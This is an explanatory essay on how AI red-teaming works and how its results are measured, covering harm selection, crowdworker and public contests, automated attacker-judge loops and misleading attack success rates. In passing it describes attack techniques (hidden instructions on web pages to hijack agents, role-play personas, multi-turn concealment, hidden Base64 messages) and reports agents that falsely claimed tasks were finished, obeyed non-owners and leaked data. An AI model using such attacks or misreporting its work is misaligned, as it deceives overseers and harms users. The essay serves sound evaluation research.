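Feffer and colleagues took their harms from a published taxonomy. Many people who build red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts for provoking bad replies) also do this, or copy their harms from an older dataset. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had created such datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones.

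Interviewees who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm. Some took prompts from AdvBench, a popular collection of harmful instructions, and another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. They chose these datasets for practical reasons, such as having few alternatives or wanting to compare their results with earlier papers. Others filtered prompts with an automatic classifier and so adopted its makers' definition of harm. Interviewees rarely challenged these definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because he disagreed with the labels.

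People made more deliberate choices when they built a dataset from scratch. One team working on social stigmas collected candidates from papers and conversations, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Selection also mattered when people reused prompts. One interviewee concentrated on illegal acts because they considered fake news about celebrities "not as severe". That ranking may be sensible, but a model that produces fake news about celebrities could still do very well on the resulting test.

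Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and examines one reply. One of the other three pointed out that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but supply them if the user hides the purpose over a longer conversation. None of the interviewees had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for poison gas takes a professional.

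They also rarely asked who would be at risk, or in what setting. If the bookshop's chatbot recommends a very violent thriller, the reply is harmless for most adults but a mistake for a nine-year-old. The two cases look the same in a dataset that records only the prompt and the reply.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about how large companies choose harms. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues prioritized people whose datasets and papers were often downloaded or cited. A student's decision about what to leave out can therefore affect many later tests.

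### What coverage means

Coverage is how much of the range of possible harms a test examines. Several interviewees used the word to mean how much of the range of possible prompts an attack explores. A team that tried a million wordings of one request for the murderer's name could have high coverage in the second sense but learn nothing about card numbers or diet advice.

Nobody has a complete list of possible harms, so a coverage figure can only describe how much of a particular list was tested. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy, which assumes the taxonomy leaves nothing out. Testing even a good list soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose the bookshop worries about ten harms, five kinds of customer and four languages, in both single questions and long conversations. That makes 400 combinations, and trying each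 one 20 times would take 8,000 conversations.

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations from 225 testers. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining up to five elements, including the rule that the model should break, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. The researchers found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. The detailed instructions made this finding possible, because a test that varied race and gender separately could have missed it.

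They then compared the topics of their conversations with those in two earlier exercises, by Anthropic and at DEF CON, and with real chats that users had flagged for undesirable behaviour. The largest group of flagged chats, 954 of 3,165, concerned advice and recommendations. The three red-teaming exercises together had 88 such conversations out of 11,626. Some of this gap arises because users may flag a reply that is merely useless, and because they could do things that the testers could not, such as upload documents. Even so, the gap suggests that red teams spend very little time on the ordinary requests that most often disappoint users.

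This comparison is better evidence about coverage than the success rates in the 2026 experiment, which measured how often attacks worked once someone had named the harm. But both support Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Before testers start work, the organisers have mostly decided which kinds of failure the report can contain.

### Can open-ended search make up the difference?

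Good testers go beyond a list, and some of the most useful findings have been surprises. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that it sometimes accidentally imitated the user's voice. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could pass a hidden message to another.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more recent exploratory exercise, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with AI agents that had email accounts, stored files and the ability to run commands on a computer. They documented eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people other than their owners or disclosed sensitive information. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. A list of forbidden outputs would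 probably not have included that failure, because a message saying that a task is complete looks harmless unless someone checks it against the state of the computer.

Automated search can also go beyond its starting point. In *CART* (2026), a system that used each result to help choose the next test found more failures than one that replayed fixed prompts, in every model where the two could be compared. The difference was largest for agents, which can fail through the documents they read or the actions they take, as well as in their final answers.

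Letting testers choose which harms to look for doesn't guarantee a wider search. Anthropic's testers and the visitors to DEF CON had looser instructions than DeepMind's testers, yet their conversations were no more varied. Anthropic's testers mostly tried to get help with malicious acts or to obtain explicit stories, while the DEF CON visitors concentrated on passwords, personal data and how the model was trained. Weidinger and colleagues think that people who can test anything tend to choose familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. However, they compared existing collections of conversations that differed in more than their instructions, so they can't prove that loose instructions caused this pattern.

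Automated systems also need a starting point. A user of *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) supplies either a category, such as hate speech, or a specific scenario, and the software generates variations on it. Even if the variations are ingenious, a user who tests for hate speech is unlikely to learn that the chatbot being tested gives dangerous diet advice.

Companies also promise very little open-ended searching for risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that most came close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The policies concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers scored only what companies promised, so companies may explore more than they commit to, as OpenAI's examples suggest.

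Open-ended search is useful, then, but earlier decisions limit what it can find. Testing through a text chat window would have missed both GPT-4o's voice imitation and the false reports of finished work in *Agents of Chaos*. The GPT-4o testers could hear the imitated voice only because they had the version that speaks, and the researchers could catch the false reports only because they had given the agents real work to do.

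Someone also has to decide whether a surprising output counts as a failure. After a round of testing, OpenAI's staff check which examples fall under an existing policy. If no policy applies, they must either write one or change what they want the model to do. They decided the imitated voice was a fault and built safeguards and tests for it. If a tester found an odder reply but nobody thought it worth a new policy, it could be missing from the results.

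## Who does the testing, and how

A red team can report only the failures that its members provoke and recognise. If nobody on the bookshop's team speaks Welsh, the team won't report that the chatbot gives away endings in Welsh, however good the instructions were. The testers may be employees and invited experts, crowdworkers paid per task, members of the public, or AI models. The table gives typical conditions for each group, though individual exercises vary a lot.

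| Testers | Access | Time | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and invited experts | Often unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Days to months | Technical or specialist knowledge | Salary, fees, prestige or future work |
| Crowdworkers | A chat window | Minutes per conversation | Varies widely, and organisers may not know it | A fee per task, which rewards speed |
| The public | A chat window or simulated setting, usually with safeguards on | Under an hour at an event, weeks in an online contest | From schoolchildren to security professionals | Curiosity, points and prizes |
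| AI models | Whatever the operator connects them to | As long as someone pays for the computing | Large numbers of attacks, often repetitive | The judge's score |

### Employees and invited experts

Employees usually have the best access to a model, and they can often ask the people who built it why it behaves as it does. Gillespie and colleagues add that salaried testers have job security and tend to understand the technology. But they may know little about the languages, history or law that bear on whether a reply is harmful. They may not be free to refuse the work, and non-disclosure agreements can prevent them from raising concerns publicly.

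Outside experts fill some of these gaps. A biologist, unlike most software engineers, can tell whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often give such experts computing credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. The company avoids employing them permanently, but an expert who hopes for a job has some reason to be lenient with the product.

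Microsoft has been involving more experts in its red-teaming. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes the company's External Red Team Alliance, through which it works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve its testing. Regional experts may notice failures that a team at headquarters would miss, such as an insult that only speakers of one dialect understand. This is still expert testing, though, because participation is limited to partners.

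### Crowdworkers paid by the task

Anthropic tried a much larger and less specialised team in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task there consisted of five conversations with a chatbot and paid $7.50 to $9.50. Workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage.

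After each message to the chatbot, the workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately didn't define "harmful". They used the workers' choices to train a second model to score how harmful a reply is, then used its scores to build safer chatbots.

The workers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes and four designs. The first design was a plain language model. The second began with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, the third generated 16 replies and offered only the least harmful, and the fourth had further training based on human preferences. As measured by the scoring model, larger chatbots with further training were harder to attack than smaller ones, while size made no clear difference to the other designs. The chatbots that chose among 16 replies were the hardest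 to attack, though often because they avoided the question.

The examples of good conversation made almost no difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same technique had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. They suggest that those prompts may have been less adversarial than people in a conversation. Testing with fixed prompts alone would have made the technique look like an effective safeguard.

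These chatbots are long obsolete, but the study is still useful evidence about crowdworkers. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 600 each. Some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word about a group, changing only the group and the word's first letter. Paying per task encourages this, because a worker earns no more for an attack that took careful thought. The count of 38,961 attacks therefore overstates how many different ideas the workers tried.

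Anthropic's staff also found a kind of attack that doesn't appear in the workers' data. The chatbot with further training would produce offensive material if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of the workers asked for harmful computer code either, although the models had learned some programming. When workers asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a workable answer from nonsense.

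To find out whether people agreed on what counted as a success, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32 for the five-point ratings and 0.49 when the researchers reduced these to yes or no. The researchers called this "poor to fair", and it means that whether a conversation was rated a success often depended on who rated it.

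### Attacker, target and judge

DeepMind ran an automated test of its Gopher chatbot in the same year. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the first round the attacking model wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew replies that the scoring model classed as offensive.

Besides training the attacker on questions that had worked, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies. With the most aggressive version of this training, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The higher success rate came with much less variety because the attacker kept producing the same line of questioning.

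A milder version produced questions about as varied and effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. Of the human attackers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the attacking model's first round. Perez and colleagues conclude that people and models find different failures and that testers should use both.

Automated testing still has an attacker, a target and a judge, but the attacker now often holds a whole conversation and adapts to the replies. To test the bookshop's chatbot, an operator gives the attacking model a goal, such as obtaining the ending of a novel, and perhaps some information about the shop. The attacker writes a message, the chatbot replies, and the judge, often another language model with written criteria, scores the reply. The attacker receives the reply and the score, and either continues, changes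 its approach or starts again. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the attacker runs out of attempts. People can then check the conversations the judge flagged. If the target is an agent that can send emails or change files, the judge also has to examine what the agent did.

The defending side can improve in the same way. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which five university teams built automated attackers and five others built AI assistants for software development. The attackers held multi-turn conversations with the assistants in a series of tournaments. A contest like this tests an assistant against opponents that its makers didn't design, which is harder to arrange when one company builds both sides.

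The judge's errors are especially troublesome because a harmful reply that it passes disappears from the results, and probably nobody will look for it. Flagging a harmless reply only wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. For example, if the bookshop's judge searches for the murderer's name, it will miss a reply that says the victim's sister did it. Perez and colleagues suggest setting the judge to flag more borderline cases, even though this produces more false alarms.

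### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON contest in Las Vegas tested eight language models. AI Village, a community of hackers interested in machine learning, organised the contest with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, published on Business Wire, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

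In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that the companies lost interest after ChatGPT's release, when stories about its failures were already putting them on the defensive. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event. White House support helped revive it, but the final agreement required the organisers to hide which company had made which model and to wait six months before disclosing the flaws.

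Participants had 50 minutes each. They chose from 21 set challenges, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, or invent a law, and earned points for each success. Some participants were experts, but CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes an 11-year-old who got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. A security researcher with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop that he had struggled.

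The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had met a challenge. Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submitted conversations, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. Only about 15% of all conversations ended in an accepted submission.

The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, while only 191 tested whether a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently. Stealing a card number is probably more fun than testing for inconsistent treatment, and success is certainly easier to recognize.

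Participants found it easier to get the models to make factual mistakes than to break their rules. ITPro Today's account of the organisers' 2024 report gives success rates of 76% for bad maths, 61% for false geography and 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking questions with false assumptions worked much better. When one participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of iron ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer.

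Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), similarly warns that ordinary people may accidentally mislead a chatbot when they talk about their preferences. This is probably the contest's most valuable result, because professionals who imitate criminals could easily have missed it.

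The results are weak evidence about any particular company's model. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection, and the published data doesn't identify them. The report's five authors included employees of Google and Cohere, whose models were in the contest, though they describe their analysis as independent.

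The judges also had trouble grading submissions. One challenge was to make a model say that some groups of people are less valuable than others, and a participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Chowdhury, one of the judges, considered this a failure by the model. Others thought the model had described the profession's usefulness to society without ranking people. At a trial event at Howard University the month before, the AI Village organiser couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the right cultural background. He concluded that final grades needed more than one person.

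### Why some people rejected the name

The closing remarks at DEF CON included a broad discussion of whether to call the exercise red-teaming. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, attribute this partly to fast-changing terminology, but they also saw real disagreement about what such an exercise is for and how to run it.

By computer security standards, the contest lacked a realistic adversary, and participants looked only for single examples of bad behaviour. AI Village wrote in 2024 that it hoped the first contest had prepared people for "the real thing". At that year's event, participants used professional testing software and wrote reports about flaws in one model. CSET called this second event "less flashy and more procedural".

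Others object that the term is too hostile. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* disliked using "red-teaming" for tests of harmful content because it treats a company's users as the enemy. Another said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users" and pointed out that red-teamers don't act like ordinary users, so their results may not apply to ordinary use.

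The two objections conflict. To meet the first, the organisers would have needed more skilled attackers with a realistic goal, which would have excluded most of the people in the room. To meet the second, they would have needed less attacking and more everyday conversation. The contest did some of each, so it was a weak security test but a fairly good way to find mistakes that an ordinary person might run into.

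### Public testing after DEF CON

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and participants, and on observation of three public events. In most exercises, organisers gathered a group of critical thinkers, gave them access to a system, invited them to provoke bad behaviour, and analysed the evidence to correct the system and test later ones. Many of the interviews date from the second half of 2023, so they describe the practice at an early stage.

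The report's main criticism is that the public can test only systems that companies have already built. A participant can show that a chatbot insults people like her, but the exercise gives her no way to say that she would rather have no chatbot. The report also warns that companies may treat the public as a resource, as social media companies did when they relied on users to flag offensive posts. But it credits public events with teaching people how these systems fail, which may be valuable even if participants find nothing new to the company.

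Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, propose that public bodies organise red-teaming exercises with the companies that build AI products. They argue that a company's own team is often too uniform and relies on the company's categories of harm, and that small firms may not be able to afford good testing. They describe three pilots from late 2024, all run with Humane Intelligence.

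The first pilot was an online contest with NIST, open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The 30 highest scorers could then join a second exercise at a security conference, where two teams tested office software from four suppliers. The third pilot was about bias and stereotypes. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models in English and regional languages.

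These designs deal with some of the problems at DEF CON. Each system in the first pilot had a specific purpose, which makes it easier to say what counts as a failure, and the third pilot recruited people who could recognise a stereotype in their own language. However, Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates or comparison with an in-house team, so they don't establish that public testers find more than in-house teams do. Several of them worked for Humane Intelligence, which had an interest in the result. Choosing the top 30 scorers made the second team more skilled but probably less like the general public.

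Commercial contests have moved further towards skilled testers. On Gray Swan's online platform, the Arena, people compete for money by breaking models' safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company redesigned the platform in October 2026 to test AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for the opening competition. Participants tried to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it would come across during its work, such as a web page.

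The public Arena uses models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes using models without safeguards. The vetted outsiders who take part can get close to an employee's level of access, but they must sign non-disclosure agreements.

The best performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical knowledge, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The Arena's community has stayed at about 15,000, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people involved. He also thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice, and the new Arena has training for beginners. Fredrikson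 has a business reason to make these claims, but if he is right that attacks are getting harder, contests open to everyone will cover less and less of what the newest systems can do.

### Whose standards, and whose work

Gillespie and colleagues are more concerned with who decides what a flaw is than with who finds the most flaws. They argue that AI companies readily admit that their products can produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when companies asked their own employees to judge users' posts. Some of these companies had a rule that was, in effect, to remove whatever made the employee feel bad, and they often underestimated harm to women and minorities.

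Inviting more kinds of people to test is the obvious remedy, but it can harm the testers. If the bookshop asks disabled readers to find out how its chatbot insults disabled people, it gets better evidence, but the readers have to provoke insults against themselves. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such arrangements can become exploitative, particularly when the testers are volunteers. They also expect companies to send more of the work to outside suppliers, often overseas, whose workers have fewer protections and less secure jobs.

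The work can also harm testers psychologically. A tester may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, plan what such a person would do, and read the result. Gillespie and colleagues point to content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to disturbing material. Unlike moderators, red-teamers have to come up with the abuse themselves, so they also risk what psychologists call moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own ethical code.

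The available evidence from actual exercises is more encouraging. Ganguli and colleagues warned the crowdworkers about the content and let them avoid topics they found upsetting. They gave the reviewers previews, so they could skip a conversation, and a group chat for support. In an optional survey they generally reported low levels of negative emotion, and some said informally that the work was fun. At DEF CON, the organisers had a therapist on call, and nobody asked for help.

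These results don't settle whether the work harms people who do it all day for years. People who disliked it could stop after a few tasks, and a contestant at DEF CON was finished in 50 minutes. Gillespie and colleagues add that a therapist may go unused because stigma keeps people from asking, even if they need help. Their paper is an essay, not a study of red teams, and they acknowledge that there is little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. They do cite one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar difficulties. Serious harm to full-time testers is plausible, but nobody seems to know how common it is.

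### How much automation helps

Automation reduces the need for testers to think like a racist, because an AI model can write the racist's messages. But people can still be exposed to offensive material before the automated test begins. The model that judged replies in DeepMind's experiment had learned from an earlier dataset of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies.

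People also have to check the results, and automation can produce a lot of them. Reading all 18,444 offensive replies from the first round at one a minute would take more than 300 hours. Perez and colleagues reduced the work by having software sort the successful questions into 100 groups. Gray Swan used automated judging in a contest it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, but institute staff still helped calibrate the judge and reviewed every appeal by hand.

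Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining workers easier to overlook and leave less money for their welfare, but a company could just as well spend the savings on better support for a smaller team. Their doubt that anyone can fully automate decisions about contentious topics on which public opinion keeps changing is harder to answer. Language models have become much better at applying written criteria since 2022, but somebody still has to write the criteria. People who understand a reply perfectly well can also disagree about how to judge it, as the DEF CON judges did over the value of doctors.

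How much automation helps therefore depends on the harm. The bookshop can plant an invented card number in its system, have an AI attacker try all night to extract it, and use a simple program to check whether the number ever appears. Nobody has to read anything unpleasant or argue about the result. An AI attacker can also produce conversations to test whether the chatbot's comments on a memoir about anorexia could hurt a reader who has the illness. But someone will have to read at least some of those conversations, preferably someone who knows the illness well, and that person may be the one most hurt by reading them.

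## How attack success is counted, and when the numbers mislead

Testers often summarize the judge's verdicts as one figure, the attack success rate. This is normally the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, rather than the share of attacks that worked. Suppose the bookshop's testers try to get the endings of 50 novels from the chatbot, using ten cover stories for each. The chatbot gives away 20 endings, each in response to only one of the ten stories. The attack success rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, although only 20 of the 500 attacks (4%) worked.

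Companies and researchers use such figures to rank models and to show progress. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on tests somebody built. Whether the model is actually safer depends on how good those tests are.

### The number and what it stands for

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a medical trial to illustrate the problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. These figures describe the people in the trial. Doctors care about future patients, so they treat the 65% as an estimate of the survival rate in a much larger population. Statisticians call that unknown rate an estimand. Calling the new treatment better requires a further judgment, because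 it may have worse side effects or cost far more.

The bookshop's 40% likewise applies only to 50 novels, ten stories, one version of the chatbot and one judge. To say what it estimates, the testers have to specify what counts as giving away an ending, which range of requests they care about, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries she gets. Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, call this specification a probabilistic threat model. They complain that many studies choose a set of prompts and a judge without first saying what the resulting number should measure.

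They argue that two rates support a claim about safety if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its own estimand. The prompts have to represent the requests that matter, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success. Error bars don't reveal a failure of either condition, because they cover only sampling error.

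### One try against 392

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a request several times and then grant it. If a request has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, it has a chance 1 - *p* of failing. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *K* of them fail is (1 - *p*)^*K*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 - (1 - *p*)^*K*.

The table shows how quickly this grows.

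| Chance per try | 10 tries | 90 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A tester can therefore turn a 1% success rate into 98% by repeating the request enough times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which works through the 90-try case, cautions that the formula may not hold for attacks that adapt to earlier replies, or for sets of requests that differ in difficulty.

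In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak method with an established one on a Llama 2 chat model from Meta. They reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the established one. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper that the 89% figure rested on 392 replies to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled only on that one. For the established method, the judge had just one reply per prompt, with no selection beforehand.

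A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would nearly always count as a success under the first procedure and nearly always as a failure under the second. The new method may still be better, but these two figures can't show it. The established method generated 500 versions of each prompt as it ran, so a fairer test could have counted the best result from 392 of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. On the larger of the two chat models they tested, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

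This result depends on how the 20% is spread across requests. Suppose two of ten requests always succeed and eight never do. The average success rate is 20%, and after 49 tries at each request, still only 20% of them will have succeeded at least once. If each of the ten instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the average for one try is still 20%, but after 49 tries all ten will almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Raising the temperature had a milder version of this effect, making many prompts less likely to succeed while giving others a small chance where they'd had practically none.

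This also makes some elaborate jailbreaks look less impressive. In a comparison of 17 methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024), the best one reached 88% on a smaller Llama 2 chat model, with about 50 tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% by sending the original prompts unchanged, 50 times each, at a high temperature. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different judges. But anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a new attack should first show that it beats sending the original prompt 50 times.

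*The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers the opposite rule, under which a goal counts only if every try succeeds. With a 50% chance per try and five tries, the rate is 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed. Either rule can be right, depending on the attacker's goal. A customer who wants to know who the murderer is needs to succeed only once, whereas someone who plans to run a spoiler website on the bookshop's chatbot needs an attack that works reliably. If the shop closes an account after five suspicious messages, a best-of-392 rate is a poor measure of what one customer can do, though it may be a good measure for a gang with 80 accounts.

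Some organisations now state clearly what they are counting. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a public contest held in November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models. Of those messages, 2.8% broke a model's safeguards, and 1,179 of the participants, or 26%, managed at least one break. The 2.8% measures how often a hostile message works, and the 26% measures what share of determined people eventually get through.

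The research organisation FAR.AI instead ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Counting tries can hide differences in cost because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, two attacks can use the same number of replies but very different amounts of computing.

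### A judge with uneven errors

Even if two systems face the same prompts the same number of times, their rates can differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly flags some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the reported rate will be

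TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 - *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems, each producing a harmful reply half the time. The judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each system. The table shows the results for 1,000 replies from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
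| Harmless replies flagged | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably worse only because the judge is stricter with it. This may be because B writes long replies that sound sinister before they turn into refusals. A published accuracy of 80% for the judge would not reveal this difference in strictness.

The distortion can be greater for safe systems. Suppose system B improves until only 10 of its 1,000 replies are harmful, while the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would correctly flag nine of those and wrongly flag 297 harmless ones, so the reported rate would be about 31% when the true rate is 1%.

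If people check a sample of replies from each system, testers can estimate the judge's two error rates and correct for them. They subtract the false positive rate from the reported rate and divide by the gap between the true and false positive rates. For system B in the table, this gives (0.60 - 0.30) / (0.90 - 0.30) = 0.5, which is the true rate. The sample must include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, and testers need a separate sample for each system and each type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely report errors in this way.

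In one case, the choice of judge reversed a ranking. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tried one jailbreak on two Claude models. Its measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. A customer choosing the safer of the two would have picked Haiku based on the first judge's results and Sonnet based on the second's.

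*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, collected 6,642 human ratings of the replies, and compared them with the verdicts of four AI judges from earlier research. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly judged 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. Combining the scores didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

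The near-chance accuracy applies to doubtful replies, not to all the replies a judge would rate in an ordinary test. People rated only replies that another AI judge had already flagged, so most of the easy cases, such as flat refusals, were missing. For the same reason, the audit can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. The raters also judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so some of the replies they called "harmful" would be useless to a criminal.

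The audit found that repeated tries can make an unreliable judge's false alarms look like successful attacks. One attack asked for up to 10,000 replies to a request and kept the one the judge rated most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge's verdicts, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the formula for repeated tries gives a 98% chance of at least one "success" in 392 tries, even against a chatbot that never says anything harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

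### Harmful prompts that weren't

The prompts can also be at fault. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts for their comparison, ten for each of 16 activities that AI companies' policies restrict. Even without any jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the prompts counted as successful, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. Rates this high mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the prompts were flawed.

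Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. The adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

They then checked all ten prompts about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with only one would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A recurring problem was that the prompts were questions about whether the model *could* do something. One was whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, with no mention of politics. Llama 3 replied that it could and requested more details, apparently interpreting this as a marketing campaign.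 Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

Whether a prompt is borderline is a matter of opinion, and Chouldechova and colleagues published a prompt-by-prompt count only for this category, so they don't establish what share of the 160 was mislabelled. But if nine prompts out of ten aren't clear violations, the category's 80% can't measure how often the models broke the policy.

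Comparing failure rates across categories is risky even when every prompt is harmful, because one set of prompts may be easier for the model to handle. A model that fails 60% of the adult content prompts and 20% of the hate speech prompts may have faced blunt requests in one category and subtle ones in the other. If both sets were representative samples of what people actually ask, the comparison would show which kind of failure is more frequent in use.

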